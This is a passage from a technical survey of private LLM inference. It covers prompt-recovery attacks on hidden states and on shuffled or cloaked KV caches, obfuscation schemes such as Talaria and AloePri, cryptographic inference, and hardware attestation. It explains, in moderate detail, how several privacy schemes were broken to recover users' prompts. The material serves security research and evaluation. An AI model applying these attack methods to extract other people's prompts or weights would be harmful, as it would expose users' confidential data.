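An attacker with the weights can often do better than an approximate reconstruction of the prompt. *Hidden No More* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, ICML 2025) describes an attack that recovers the prompt one token at a time. The attack works because hidden states, like cached keys and values, depend only on the current token and the ones before it.

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and the prompt is "ab". The attacker runs each token through the layers and finds that "a" produces the first hidden state. The attacker then tries "aa", "ab" and "ac", and finds that "ab" produces the second. For a vocabulary of V tokens and a prompt of N tokens, this takes at most V × N attempts, although there are V^N possible prompts.

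The same calculation gives slightly different results on different GPUs, so the attack accepts a close match. It also uses a language model's predictions to try the most likely tokens first, which reduces the average to about 100 attempts per token. Recovering a 50-token prompt takes around two minutes. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (2025), the team's fuller account, gives results for 1,000 prompts at six depths, from layer 1 to layer 26. The attack perfectly recovered every prompt from Gemma-2-2B, whose last layer is the 26th, and at least 99.7% of prompts from Llama-3.1-8B.

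In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) explain why such attacks work so well. They prove that, for standard models with random starting weights, two different prompts produce different final hidden states with probability one, and that ordinary training preserves this property, called injectivity. They also compared billions of prompt pairs on real models and found none that shared a state.

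Their recovery algorithm, SipIt, perfectly reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each from GPT-2 Small, in 28 seconds on average. It also made no errors on 50 shorter prompts with versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits. SipIt needs the hidden states at every position. The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone identifies the prompt, but nobody has an efficient way to recover the prompt from it. Nikolaou and colleagues call hidden states "the prompt in disguise" and argue that the law should protect them like the prompt itself.

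The theorem doesn't guarantee recovery if the user adds noise. SipIt is certain to succeed only when the noise is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. More noise may protect the prompt, but it can also make the answer worse. Ye and colleagues tried a gentler distortion. The user's device shrinks each token's hidden state by a random factor after each of the first nine layers, then enlarges it again after the tenth. For Llama-3-8B, this reduced the word overlap in their search attack from 91% after ten layers in the earlier test to 45% on reading-comprehension texts. The model's score on school mathematics fell from 77.8% to 72.6%.

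That is a modest loss of quality, but Ye and colleagues used a lenient privacy standard, counting a text as protected if the overlap was below 50%. Their example of a text just above that limit still mentions Indianapolis, a motor racing museum and its move to its current building. A user who wants to hide the subject of a document would need much stronger protection.

### Shuffling and rotating the numbers

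Another approach scrambles the hidden states with a secret rule and changes the weights to match. Suppose a hidden state is (2, 5, 1), and the next step multiplies it by the weights (4, 1, 3) and adds up the results:

2 × 4 + 5 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 16

Now move the first number in both lists to the end. The server gets (5, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 4), and calculates

5 × 1 + 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 16

The answer is the same, although the server never saw the original order. In matrix form, if P is the shuffle and Pᵀ reverses it, then

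(hP)(PᵀW) = hW

A rotation, which mixes the numbers instead of reordering them, cancels in the same way. But many steps in a model apply a nonlinear function to each number separately. These steps still work on a shuffled list but give wrong results on a rotated one, so designers often use shuffles for these steps.

STIP, an early scheme of this kind, uses three parties. According to Dria's *Towards Feasible Private Distributed LLM Inference*, two of them share the inference while the third chooses the shuffles and updates the weights. *PermLLM* (2024) combines shuffles with cryptography, doing most of the arithmetic on encrypted or split-up numbers and revealing shuffled values only for the steps that cryptography handles slowly.

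Thomas and colleagues found an attack that defeats these designs and a similar scheme, *CENTAUR* (2024). The schemes seem secure because there are so many possible shuffles. A list of 4,096 numbers, the size of a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B, has more than 10^13,000 possible orders. *CENTAUR* noted that no existing work had broken shuffled states, but the attack followed within months.

Sorting lets the attacker ignore the shuffle, because (2, 5, 1) and (5, 1, 2) both become (1, 2, 5). The attacker can run a candidate token through the model, sort the result, and compare it with the sorted version of the observed state. Two different tokens hardly ever produce the same set of 4,096 numbers, so the token-by-token attack still works. It normally requires the original weights, though Thomas and colleagues say they can relax this requirement for STIP and Centaur.

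The team's alternative, *Cascade*, divides the tokens among several parties so that none of them sees enough hidden states to reconstruct the prompt. This works only if the parties don't pool what they see, so it offers no protection if one company runs all the servers.

### A scheme that changed its shuffle every time

KV-Cloak protects a server's stored key-value cache. It combines a shuffle with rotations, so sorting alone doesn't defeat it. For each block of b tokens, the server stores

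C = S · P · (V · M + A)

Here V contains the value vectors, one row per token, and M rotates each row. A adds a secret marker to one row, P shuffles the rows, and S mixes them together. KV-Cloak picks a new P for every block but reuses S, M and the marker.

In *When Shuffling Fails* (November 2026), Yi, Cheng and colleagues showed how to exploit that reuse. The attacker can read the stored cache, knows the public model, and can send prompts. They send a prompt that repeats a single token. This makes all the rows of V identical, so shuffling them changes only the position of the marker. For a block of 16 tokens, the number of possible results falls from about 21 trillion to 16.

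The attacker subtracts these results from one another. The repeated data cancels, leaving only a product of the marker and the difference between two columns of S. From this the attacker can calculate the marker and S, and then find M because the attacker knows the repeated token's true values. The attacker can then unscramble other customers' blocks if the server protected them with the same secrets.

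Yi and colleagues tested this on 3,000 real user prompts and recovered all the tokens in every GPU test, though not their order within each block. A language model then put the tokens in order, and on a subset of the prompts the resulting text scored 0.947 out of 1 for similarity in meaning to the original. Order mattered less for a password or card number. An attacker with a list of 100 candidates could use the recovered tokens to pick the right one 97.5% of the time. KV-Cloak's developers confirmed the vulnerability.

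Changing the row secrets regularly stops the attacker from reusing what they learned. Yi and colleagues instead recommend encrypting the stored blocks with a standard method. This is better, but it protects the blocks only in storage.

### Talaria

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, ACL 2026) presents Talaria, which tries to protect both the prompt and the weights by dividing every layer between a virtual machine and the provider's ordinary GPUs, which hold the weights. The virtual machine runs in the provider's data centre, but the provider can't read its memory. The client verifies the virtual machine through attestation, a statement signed by the hardware saying which code is running.

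The virtual machine handles the steps that don't use large weight matrices, such as comparing queries with keys and choosing the next token. The GPUs multiply by the weights, which is most of the computation. Before sending a number to the GPUs, the virtual machine hides it by adding a random mask. If the number is 7, the mask 5 and the weight 3, the GPU receives 12 and returns 36. The virtual machine subtracts 5 × 3 = 15 and gets 21, which is 7 × 3.

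To do this, the virtual machine has to know the mask multiplied by the weight without knowing the weight. Talaria solves the problem as follows:

1. During set-up, the virtual machine sends the GPUs a matrix B of random numbers. For each weight matrix W, they return BW, which the virtual machine stores.
2. The client sends the prompt to the virtual machine through an encrypted channel, and the virtual machine converts it into embeddings.
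3. For each step, the virtual machine picks new secret random numbers R and adds the mask RB to the hidden states E. It sends E + RB to the GPUs.
4. The GPUs return (E + RB)W. The virtual machine subtracts R(BW), leaving exactly EW.
5. The virtual machine completes the layer and repeats the exchange for the next one. After the last layer it chooses a token, and at the end it sends the client the answer.

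The provider sees the weights, the masked states and the lengths of the prompt and answer. The virtual machine has access to the text, the cache and BW. The client should see only the prompt and answer.

Huang and colleagues tested Talaria with an attack that trains a classifier to recognise tokens from hidden states. The attack recovered 97.56% of prompt tokens without protection and 1.34% with it. Talaria's answers were identical to the original model's. With Qwen3-8B and a 256-token input, the virtual machine needed 8.3 GB of memory, about half as much as running the whole model inside it. Talaria was also faster than running the whole model there, but it can't process several customers' prompts together as an ordinary server does, so the first token takes longer to arrive.

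However, the mask covers only half of the possible directions by default. If B had as many rows as a hidden state has numbers, the virtual machine could calculate W from BW, so Talaria uses half as many. Take a hidden state of two numbers, (7, 4), and let B be (1, 2). The provider receives (7 + r, 4 + 2r) for an unknown r. Doubling the first number and subtracting the second gives 10, whatever r is, so the provider learns something exact about the hidden state.

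In Qwen3-8B, the provider can obtain 2,048 such equations for every token. The provider has the embedding table, so at the first layer it could calculate the same 2,048 values for each token in the vocabulary and look for a match. Because embeddings lie far apart, this would probably identify nearly all the tokens.

Huang and colleagues acknowledged the gap and tested their classifier on the uncovered part, where it recovered 1.24% of tokens at the default setting. But it recovered only 6.35% even when the mask covered just 1% of the directions, compared with 96.87% with no mask. The low scores may be due more to the classifier's weakness than to Talaria's protection. Until someone tries direct matching, the reported 1.34% is weak evidence that the prompt is safe.

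The design also assumes an honest-but-curious provider, so it doesn't cover one that bypasses the attested software. It excludes side channels and physical attacks on the hardware. The client can learn the model's structure, but Huang and colleagues consider this acceptable because most models have similar structures. The weights are safe only if the client can't read the virtual machine's memory. A client who could read it would see the inputs and outputs of each multiplication, and could calculate the weights from enough examples.

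### AloePri

*Towards Privacy-Preserving LLM Inference via Covariant Obfuscation (Technical Report)* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and Nanjing University, describes AloePri, which is designed for existing data centres and needs no special hardware. The client shuffles the model's vocabulary, so that "doctor" might become "volcano" and "volcano" might become "seven". It sends the prompt in this code, the server's altered model answers in the same code, and the client translates the answer back.

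The server could break a plain code by comparing the altered embedding table with the public one and matching the rows. The client therefore also adds noise to the table and transforms the weights throughout the model with secret matrices that cancel during inference. Preparing DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, which has 671 billion parameters, took about eight hours on the client's processors. After that, each token took 19.6 milliseconds instead of 19.1.

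Changing the weights along with the text preserves much more quality than changing the text alone. On Qwen2.5-14B, two methods that replace words at random reduced the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 82% to 51% and 38%, even though they left more than half of the tokens unchanged. AloePri, which changes both, scored 81%. The table shows how AloePri did on other models against an attack that tries to match the altered weights with the originals.

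| Model | MMLU score, original | MMLU score, AloePri | Tokens recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 65.9% | 63.5% | 2.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 91.7% | 90.7% | 4.8% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 83.5% | 83.6% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.6% | 86.2% | 19.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.6% | 84.6% | 25.1% |

For every model, the attack recovered less than 3% of personal details such as names and phone numbers, so many of the tokens it found were probably ordinary words. AloePri also resisted the inversion attack from *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2025). That attack recovered 87% of tokens from the attention scores when noise was the only protection, and none when all the protections were used.

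The fixed code is still a weakness. "Doctor" becomes "volcano" every time, so a provider can count how often each coded token appears and compare the counts with ordinary text. When the team gave the attacker other text from the same medical collection, the right token was among the attacker's top 100 guesses 16.5% of the time. A provider that learns the original of one long prompt, perhaps because the user publishes it, can also read its tokens wherever they appear in other prompts. Changing the code would help, but the client would have to prepare and upload the model again. Lin and colleagues say they aim to stop "constrained attackers", not worst-case ones.

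In its basic form, AloePri doesn't protect the weights, because the client needs them to make the altered model. It therefore suits a company that wants to run an open-weight model on rented machines, but not a provider with a secret model. Lin and colleagues suggest, but haven't built, a version in which the provider sends encrypted weights and the client alters them without decrypting them. Each client also needs its own copy of the model on the server, which is expensive for a model with 671 billion parameters.

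### How to test a new scheme

A customer or provider can ask four questions about any new disguise.

1. What does the scheme assume about the adversary? A realistic provider can send its own prompts through the system, store everything and compare months of traffic. If the scheme relies on several parties, check whether one company controls them all. A large number of possible keys isn't a proof of security.
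2. Has anyone attacked it with full knowledge of the weights? The tests should include token-by-token matching, prompts that repeat one token, and many requests that use the same secret. The same attack should also succeed when the testers weaken the protection. If it doesn't, its failure against the full scheme means little.
3. What does the client learn about the model? Count the layers and tables that the client receives, and ask what several clients could work out together. In Talaria, for example, two copies of BW made with different matrices B would normally be enough to calculate the weights at the default setting, so the provider must never issue a second one.
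4. How much slower is it on a busy server? The fair comparison is an ordinary service that processes many customers' requests together. Lin and colleagues timed AloePri with at most four simultaneous requests, and those timings don't include the cost of keeping a separate model for every client.

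## Computing on encrypted prompts

Cryptographic methods let a server run a model on a prompt that nobody there can read. Unlike the disguises that researchers have broken, these methods have security proofs. To read the prompt, an attacker would have to solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is intractable, or get help from a party that is supposed to stay independent.

The two main methods are secret sharing, which splits every number between several parties, and homomorphic encryption, which lets a server calculate with numbers that stay encrypted. Both can also keep the weights from the user. They have become much faster since 2023 but are still too slow for an ordinary chatbot.

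### Secret sharing

Suppose the user's prompt contains the number x = 7 and the provider's model contains the weight w = 5. The user splits 7 into two random-looking shares, 10 and −3, and sends −3 to the provider. The provider splits 5 into 2 and 3, and sends 2 to the user. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed limit, so every possible value of a single share is equally likely, whatever the secret is.

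Adding two secrets is easy, because each party just adds its own shares. Multiplication is harder, because the product mixes one party's shares with the other's. The usual solution is a random triple prepared in advance, three numbers a, b and c with c = a · b. The parties hold these in shares too, so neither knows them. With a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12, the multiplication works like this:

1. Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of x, and its share of b from its share of w.
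2. The parties exchange the results and add them up, which gives x − a = 4 and w − b = 1. These two differences don't reveal x or w, because a and b are random and secret.
3. Each party calculates its share of the product, using the formula

x · w = c + (x − a) · b + (w − b) · a + (x − a)(w − b)

= 12 + 4 · 4 + 1 · 3 + 4 · 1 = 35

| | User's share | Provider's share | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10 | −3 | 7 |
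| w | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| a | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| b | −1 | 5 | 4 |
| c | 20 | −8 | 12 |
| x − a | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| w − b | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| x · w | 28 | 7 | 35 |

In the last row, only the user adds the public term 4 · 1, so that it counts once. The same method works for whole matrices. The parties must use each triple only once, because if they used the same a to hide two numbers, subtracting one published difference from the other would reveal how far apart the numbers were.

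An independent dealer can prepare the triples, but a dealer who knows that a = 3 and sees the difference x − a = 4 can work out that x = 7. The parties can avoid the dealer by producing triples together, for example through oblivious transfer. Zeng and colleagues define oblivious transfer as a protocol in which a sender offers two messages and a receiver obtains one. The sender doesn't learn which one, and the receiver learns nothing about the other.

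The shares can also go to several servers instead of the user and the provider. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) used three parties. It was the first system of this kind tested on a model with 7 billion parameters, and it took about five minutes to produce one token. As with Cascade, the protection fails if the parties pool what they hold.

### Homomorphic encryption

With homomorphic encryption, only the user holds the key, so the method doesn't rely on independent parties. Most systems for language models use a scheme called CKKS, after the initials of its four inventors. CKKS gives approximate results, but language models tolerate small rounding errors.

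A toy version with ordinary numbers shows the principle. Let the user's secret key be s = 7, and let all numbers wrap around at 1,000. To encrypt 3.2, the user's software scales it up to 320, adds a small random error of 1 and picks a random number, 413. The encrypted number, or ciphertext, is the pair

(413, −413 · 7 + 320 + 1) = (413, 430)

To decrypt the ciphertext, the software calculates 413 · 7 + 430 = 3,321, which wraps around to 321 and stands for 3.21. To multiply the secret by a weight of 2, the server doubles both parts of the ciphertext to get (826, 860), which it can do without knowing the key. The user decrypts this as 826 · 7 + 860 = 6,642, which wraps around to 642 and stands for 6.42. The correct answer is 6.4, so the error has doubled from 0.01 to 0.02.

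Without the error, anyone who knew one of the encrypted numbers could solve an equation for the key. In real CKKS, the key and the random number are polynomials with tens of thousands of coefficients, and security depends on a problem called ring learning with errors, which nobody has found an efficient way to solve. Designers usually choose the sizes so that the best known attack would take about 2^128 steps.

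*Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, uses polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and a wrap-around limit 1,763 bits long. Each ciphertext holds 32,768 numbers, and one operation acts on all of them, which saves a great deal of time. However, a ciphertext can take up to 29 megabytes, while the same numbers would take 66 kilobytes in an ordinary 16-bit format.

The server sometimes has to combine numbers from different positions in the list, which it does by rotating the list. For example, to multiply (5, 6) by a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it multiplies the list by one diagonal of the matrix, (1, 4). It then rotates the list to (6, 5), multiplies that by the other diagonal, (2, 3), and adds the results:

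(1 · 5, 4 · 6) + (2 · 6, 3 · 5) = (17, 39)

Here the weights are unencrypted, so multiplying encrypted data by them takes fairly little compute. In attention, the queries, keys and values all come from the prompt, so the server has to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which takes more compute per multiplication.

Most weights are not whole numbers, so the server has to scale them up too. To multiply by 1.37, it multiplies by 137 and then divides by 100, which also divides the wrap-around limit by 100. After a few dozen multiplications in a row, the limit is too small to continue, and the server has to refresh the ciphertext. This step, called bootstrapping, restores a large limit without decrypting anything, but it is slow and adds some error.

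*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 18.8 milliseconds per refresh on an H100 GPU, and a model needs many refreshes in every layer. Hybrid systems can reduce or avoid this delay by using homomorphic encryption for the large matrix multiplications and secret sharing for the other steps. *FESC* (2026), for instance, does no refreshing.

### Steps that aren't sums and products

Both methods handle sums and products well, but a transformer also needs other functions. Softmax uses exponentials and division. Normalisation, which keeps hidden states at a stable size, divides by a square root. The feed-forward networks use curved activation functions.

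With secret sharing, the parties can calculate these functions using special protocols. In a garbled circuit, for example, one party scrambles a circuit of logic gates and the other runs it without seeing the values. Many of these protocols need several rounds of messages for every layer, so they are much slower over the internet than between machines in the same building. Function secret sharing, a newer technique, reduces this delay by giving the parties large keys in advance.

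With CKKS, the server replaces each function with a polynomial, which consists only of sums and products. The polynomial can be a good approximation within its intended range and useless outside it. For instance, 1 + x + x²/2 roughly approximates the exponential function near zero. At x = −0.5 it gives 0.625, close to the correct value of 0.607, but at x = −4 it gives 5 instead of 0.018.

In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the range of values on sample texts and widened it by 20% for safety. An unusual prompt could still produce a value outside that range and corrupt the answer. The server wouldn't detect this, because the value is encrypted.

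A wider range of inputs also needs a polynomial of higher degree, which takes more multiplications. In language models, a few extremely large internal values widen this range. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML*, reduced these values by putting fixed, public tokens before the prompt. The largest input to normalisation fell from 2,244 to 7.65. They also rotated the hidden states to spread large values over many positions, and built the rotation into the weights so that it added little computation at run time.

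For softmax, both teams use a formula that turns the result for small scores into the result for scores twice as large:

Softmax(2x)ᵢ = Softmax(x)ᵢ² / Σⱼ Softmax(x)ⱼ²

Suppose softmax gives two tokens shares of 1/4 and 3/4. Their squares are 1/16 and 9/16, which add up to 10/16. Dividing each square by this sum gives 0.1 and 0.9, the shares softmax would give if the scores were doubled. The server can therefore shrink the scores until a simple polynomial is accurate, then repeat the squaring and dividing to undo the shrinking, one doubling at a time. Fan and colleagues needed two doublings in most layers and five in the last.

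### How accurate the answers are

In tests so far, the approximations have had little effect on the model's predictions. When Fan and colleagues replaced the functions in Llama-3-8B with polynomials, perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, rose from 12.67 to 12.79 on about 1,000 tokens. This test ran on unencrypted data, and the paper has only a placeholder for the result with encryption. In a separate test on one prompt, three encrypted runs all produced the expected next token.

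Park and colleagues simulated the errors of encrypted arithmetic in the same model. Errors of about 1/4,096 left its perplexity unchanged at 6.13, but errors of 1/512 raised it to 6.33. When You and colleagues ran the model under encryption, they found a relative error of only 0.035% in the final hidden states. These tests don't cover long answers, in which one wrong token can change everything that follows.

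Many systems avoid difficult functions by changing the model. *PowerSoftmax*, for example, proposes a variant of attention that is easier to approximate, but the developer has to train the model with it. *SoK: Private LLM Inference using Approximate Homomorphic Encryption* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 CKKS systems, which handle models of up to 8 billion parameters. Only 20% of the implementations ran an unmodified model with the whole prompt encrypted. Those that did kept high accuracy, so a provider probably doesn't need to retrain its model.

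### Writing an answer

The server needs each new token for the next pass but can't read it under encryption. One option is for the server to send the encrypted logits to the user's device, which decrypts them, picks a token, and sends back the token's encrypted embedding. This requires a round trip for every token and reveals all the logits to the user.

The user's device also needs the embedding table, as it does in Fan and colleagues' design. For Llama-3-8B, the table contains about 525 million numbers, or 6.5% of the model's weights. Alternatively, the server can pick the token under encryption. In *MOAI* (2026), finding the highest of 128,256 logits took 2.5 seconds.

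### Speed, traffic and hardware

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 cryptographic systems. The size of the largest model run with full protection rose from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024, and hasn't risen since. One system has run a 70-billion-parameter model, but it encrypts only part of the computation. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 200 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model.

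The review compares the resources four systems need to process one token. SIGMA uses secret sharing with keys from a dealer, PUMA uses three-party secret sharing, BumbleBee combines secret sharing with homomorphic encryption, and NEXUS uses only homomorphic encryption.

| System | Time per token, 7 to 13 billion parameters | Data exchanged per token | Projected time per token, 70 billion parameters |
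|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA | 23–38 seconds, without preparation | 12–19 GB, plus 255–419 GB of keys | 2 minutes |
| PUMA | 2.7 minutes | 2.1 GB | 27 minutes |
| BumbleBee | 14 minutes | 5.6 GB | 2.3 hours |
| NEXUS, one query | 28 minutes | Not listed | 4 hours |
| NEXUS, 32 queries together | 52 seconds per query | Not listed | 7.6 minutes |

PUMA's figure is lower than the five minutes in its paper because it covers only the second token, after the system has processed the prompt. The projections are extrapolated from much smaller models, in some cases from a single model size, so only their order of magnitude is meaningful.

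SIGMA looks fastest, but the size of its keys is a serious obstacle. For a 70-billion-parameter model, they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, and sending them would take 20 minutes even over a fast local network. *FuseFSS* (2026) automatically generates the protocols for SIGMA's difficult functions, but it still has to prepare keys for each inference.

BumbleBee needs no dealer, but a 300-token answer would require 1.7 terabytes of traffic. At 100 megabits per second, the data for one token would take seven and a half minutes to transfer. NEXUS avoids most of this traffic but is reasonably fast only when it processes 32 queries together. Because each ciphertext is encrypted under one key, those queries would normally have to come from the same user.

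The latest CKKS systems are much faster than NEXUS. These are the times for processing 128 encrypted prompt tokens, before the model writes an answer:

| System | Model | Hardware | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 8 RTX 4090 GPUs | 85 seconds |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 GPU | 366 seconds |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 1 H100 GPU | 94.5 seconds |
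| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 8 H100 GPUs | 25.3 seconds |

Much of the improvement comes from organising the computation better. Fan et al. found that an earlier packing method spent more time converting weights into the right format than multiplying by them. Reusing the converted weights and rearranging the packed numbers made the whole model 4.5 times as fast. Software by You et al. automatically divides the work between GPUs, but eight H100s were only 3.7 times as fast as one because many steps have to wait for earlier ones.

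Generating the answer is the bigger problem. Park and colleagues estimate 33 seconds for each output token on their eight GPUs, so a 300-token answer would take about two and three-quarter hours. They timed one layer and multiplied by 32, leaving out the time needed to choose each token.

Their system also accepts a longer prompt if most of it is public. In their test, the first 3,968 tokens were unencrypted and the last 128 were secret. This would suit someone who adds a few confidential details to a long set of standard instructions. The secret part has to come last because each token's hidden states depend on all the tokens before it.

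### How much slower than ordinary inference

BERT-base, a small model that typically classifies text, allows a comparison on the same type of GPU. Ordinary inference takes 4.5 milliseconds on an A100, according to *EncFormer* (2026), and You and colleagues' encrypted version takes 24.6 seconds. The slowdown is therefore

24.6 / 0.0045 ≈ 5,500

EncFormer, a hybrid system, is about 30,000 times slower than ordinary inference.

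The slowdown from encryption can be roughly estimated for Llama-3-8B. Its weights take up 16 gigabytes at two bytes each, and eight RTX 4090s can together read about 8 terabytes per second. Ordinary inference has to read all the weights for each token, which takes at least 2 milliseconds on this hardware. Park and colleagues' layer timings imply 34 seconds for encrypted inference with this model, up to 17,000 times as long. Al Badawi and colleagues also put the gap at roughly four orders of magnitude, and Das and colleagues put it at three to five.

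These figures understate the difference for a busy provider. An ordinary server reads the weights once and uses them for many customers' tokens, but an encrypted system has to do most of its work separately for each user. At $2 an hour for an H100, the rate Hyperstack paid to run K3, the 94.5 seconds of computation for a prompt of roughly 100 words costs about five cents, before generating any of the answer. A million prompt tokens would cost about $410.

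It is also hard to tell which system is best. Das and colleagues checked all 1,891 pairs of systems and found only one pair whose published results were directly comparable. The others differed in their models, their security assumptions or what they counted, such as preparation time. Better cryptography contributed to the reported gains in 49 of the 62 papers, but never on its own. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Private Transformer-Based Model Inference*, partly addressed this problem by rerunning representative systems under standard conditions. Buyers should do the same with their own prompts and network.

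For now, homomorphic encryption is most useful for short tasks on small models. For example, a hospital could use BERT-base to sort encrypted messages by urgency, which takes one pass through the model, whereas generating text can take hundreds. The version by You and colleagues takes 4.9 seconds on eight H100s. Andreoletti and colleagues regard fully homomorphic encryption as a long-term goal for larger models, which protected hardware can already handle.

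### What remains exposed

The server still learns the prompt's length, and it usually learns the answer's length from the number of passes through the model. Unlike ordinary streaming, this encryption can hide the number of letters in each token, because ciphertexts of the same type have the same size whatever they contain. The user's software can hide the prompt's length by adding dummy tokens, but this requires more computation.

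In these systems, the model's structure is usually public, including the number of layers and their dimensions. In the CKKS systems above, the weights stay on the server unencrypted, so a host or an intruder could copy them. The user never receives most of the weights, but Fan and colleagues treat them as public and don't prove that the encrypted results reveal nothing about them. Secret sharing, as used in PUMA, can hide the weights from each individual server.

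No cryptographic method hides the answer from the user, who may collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. Encrypting the model's computation also doesn't protect the rest of an app. Many apps search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, and the search can reveal the question. Yaluhin (2026), in *SoK: Confidential Transformer Inference and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found no design that keeps this process confidential from query to answer.

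A party that cheats can also corrupt the result. In the secret-sharing example, the provider could add 1 to its final share, and the parties would get 36 instead of 35 without noticing. With homomorphic encryption, the server could run a smaller model or skip some layers, and the user would have no direct way to tell.

Cheating may also endanger the key if the user's software is careless. In the toy example, the server knows the ciphertext (413, 430). If the software sent back the exact decrypted value, 321, perhaps in an error report, the server could solve

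413 · s + 430 = 321 (mod 1,000)

and find the key, s = 7. The software should therefore never share exact decrypted values, even if the text itself seems harmless.

Few systems include checks that detect cheating. Of the 62 systems that Das and colleagues reviewed, 55 assume honest-but-curious parties and only four protect against malicious ones. The security assumption was unclear in the other three.

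## How protected hardware hides prompts and weights

Unlike the cryptographic methods, protected hardware decrypts the prompt, but it does so inside a machine that the operator can't look into. Working on decrypted data lets the model run at close to normal speed, though the user has to trust the chipmakers.

### The protected virtual machine and its GPU

Cloud companies usually divide a server into virtual machines, which are simulated computers. The program that runs them, the hypervisor, can normally read all their memory. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes how recent server processors prevent this. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that it generates and never exposes to software. An administrator who copies the memory gets only scrambled data, and the processor can also detect tampering. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

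The protection must also extend to the GPUs. NVIDIA's H100 and its newer B200 have a confidential mode for this purpose. The virtual machine and the GPU set up a secure session, then encrypt everything they send each other. On a server with several B200s, the GPUs also encrypt the data that passes between them.

According to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, the decrypted data stays in the GPU's private memory during the calculation. The GPU also switches off its debugging and measurement features, which could reveal that data. A company can attach an older GPU without a confidential mode to a protected virtual machine, but data then travels between the two unencrypted, and the white paper warns that this arrangement isn't fully secure.

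### One session, from measurement to answer

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, sells Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate deployment of a model. In September 2026 it added a version that runs on protected hardware. Cohere's *Remote Attestation* describes how a session works. On AMD processors, the steps are:

1. When the machine starts, the hardware measures its software. It calculates a hash, a short fingerprint, of the firmware, the operating system's kernel, the inference program and its settings. The GPU's firmware and driver get fingerprints too.
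2. The virtual machine generates a pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and that key never leaves the protected memory.
3. A small program on the customer's side, called the proxy, sends the virtual machine a random number (a nonce). The processor signs a report containing the measurements, the public key and the nonce. It signs with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
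4. The proxy checks the signature against AMD's certificates and asks an NVIDIA service to check the GPU's report. It compares the measurements with the published values, and confirms that debugging is off and the GPU is in confidential mode. If anything doesn't match, it refuses to connect.
5. The proxy encrypts the prompt with the public key and sends it. Cohere's load balancer can forward the message to the right server but can't read it.
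6. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer, which the proxy decrypts.

The evidence in the third step is therefore

evidence = Sign(measurements, public key, nonce)

If an engineer at Cohere added one line that saved every prompt to disk, the new program would have a different fingerprint, so the proxy wouldn't connect. If the report didn't include the public key, the host could pass on a genuine report but substitute its own key, then decrypt the prompts on the way. Without the nonce, the host could replay an old report from before it tampered with the machine.

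On Intel processors, the virtual machine sends its evidence to Intel Trust Authority, an online service run by Intel. If everything matches, the service issues a signed token, valid for only a few minutes, and the proxy checks it. The customer has to trust one more service but gets a better record. Cohere notes that an outside auditor can later verify a token signed by Intel, whereas on AMD machines the proxy signs the record with its own temporary key, so the signature can't serve as proof to anyone else.

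Key exchange can come before or after attestation. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, describes a prototype on an H100 that establishes session keys before attestation. This is just as safe if the client sends no prompt until attestation has tied the key to the protected machine. Google Cloud offers a software kit that lets other companies add a similar exchange to their apps.

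### From a fingerprint to readable code

Attestation proves which program is running, but not that the program is harmless. Any program running inside the virtual machine can read the prompt, and one that sends prompts to its author would still pass attestation if its fingerprint were on the approved list.

Someone outside the company therefore has to read the source code and confirm that the approved program was built from it. The best way is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file. An auditor can then compile the published code, calculate its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the attestation report. For programs without a reproducible build, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either having experts use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or having everyone use a program that an independent group has built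 and checked.

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets a lower standard for most business deployments. Under it, the parties don't need full access to each other's source code if they agree on signed builds, permitted network connections, logging rules and who gets the keys. That may satisfy two companies with a contract, but a user who can't read the code still has to trust its author about what the program does with prompts.

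### Unlocking the weights only for an approved machine

Attestation can protect the provider in the same way. A provider that rents machines from a host normally has to put readable weights on them. With protected hardware, it can upload encrypted weights and keep the key until a machine proves that it is running approved software. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design, this works as follows:

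1. The provider encrypts the weights and stores them with the host. The key stays in a key management service, a system that stores keys and applies rules about who may use them.
2. The host starts a protected virtual machine containing a loader, a general program that can load and run different models. The loader contains no secrets.
3. The virtual machine generates a temporary key pair and sends the key service an attestation report that includes the public key.
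4. The key service checks the report. If the measurements match, it encrypts the weight key with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The virtual machine decrypts the weight key, then uses it to decrypt the weights inside its protected memory.

A host that copies the disk gets only encrypted weights. If the host changes the loader to write the decrypted weights to a file, the measurement changes and the key service does not send the key.

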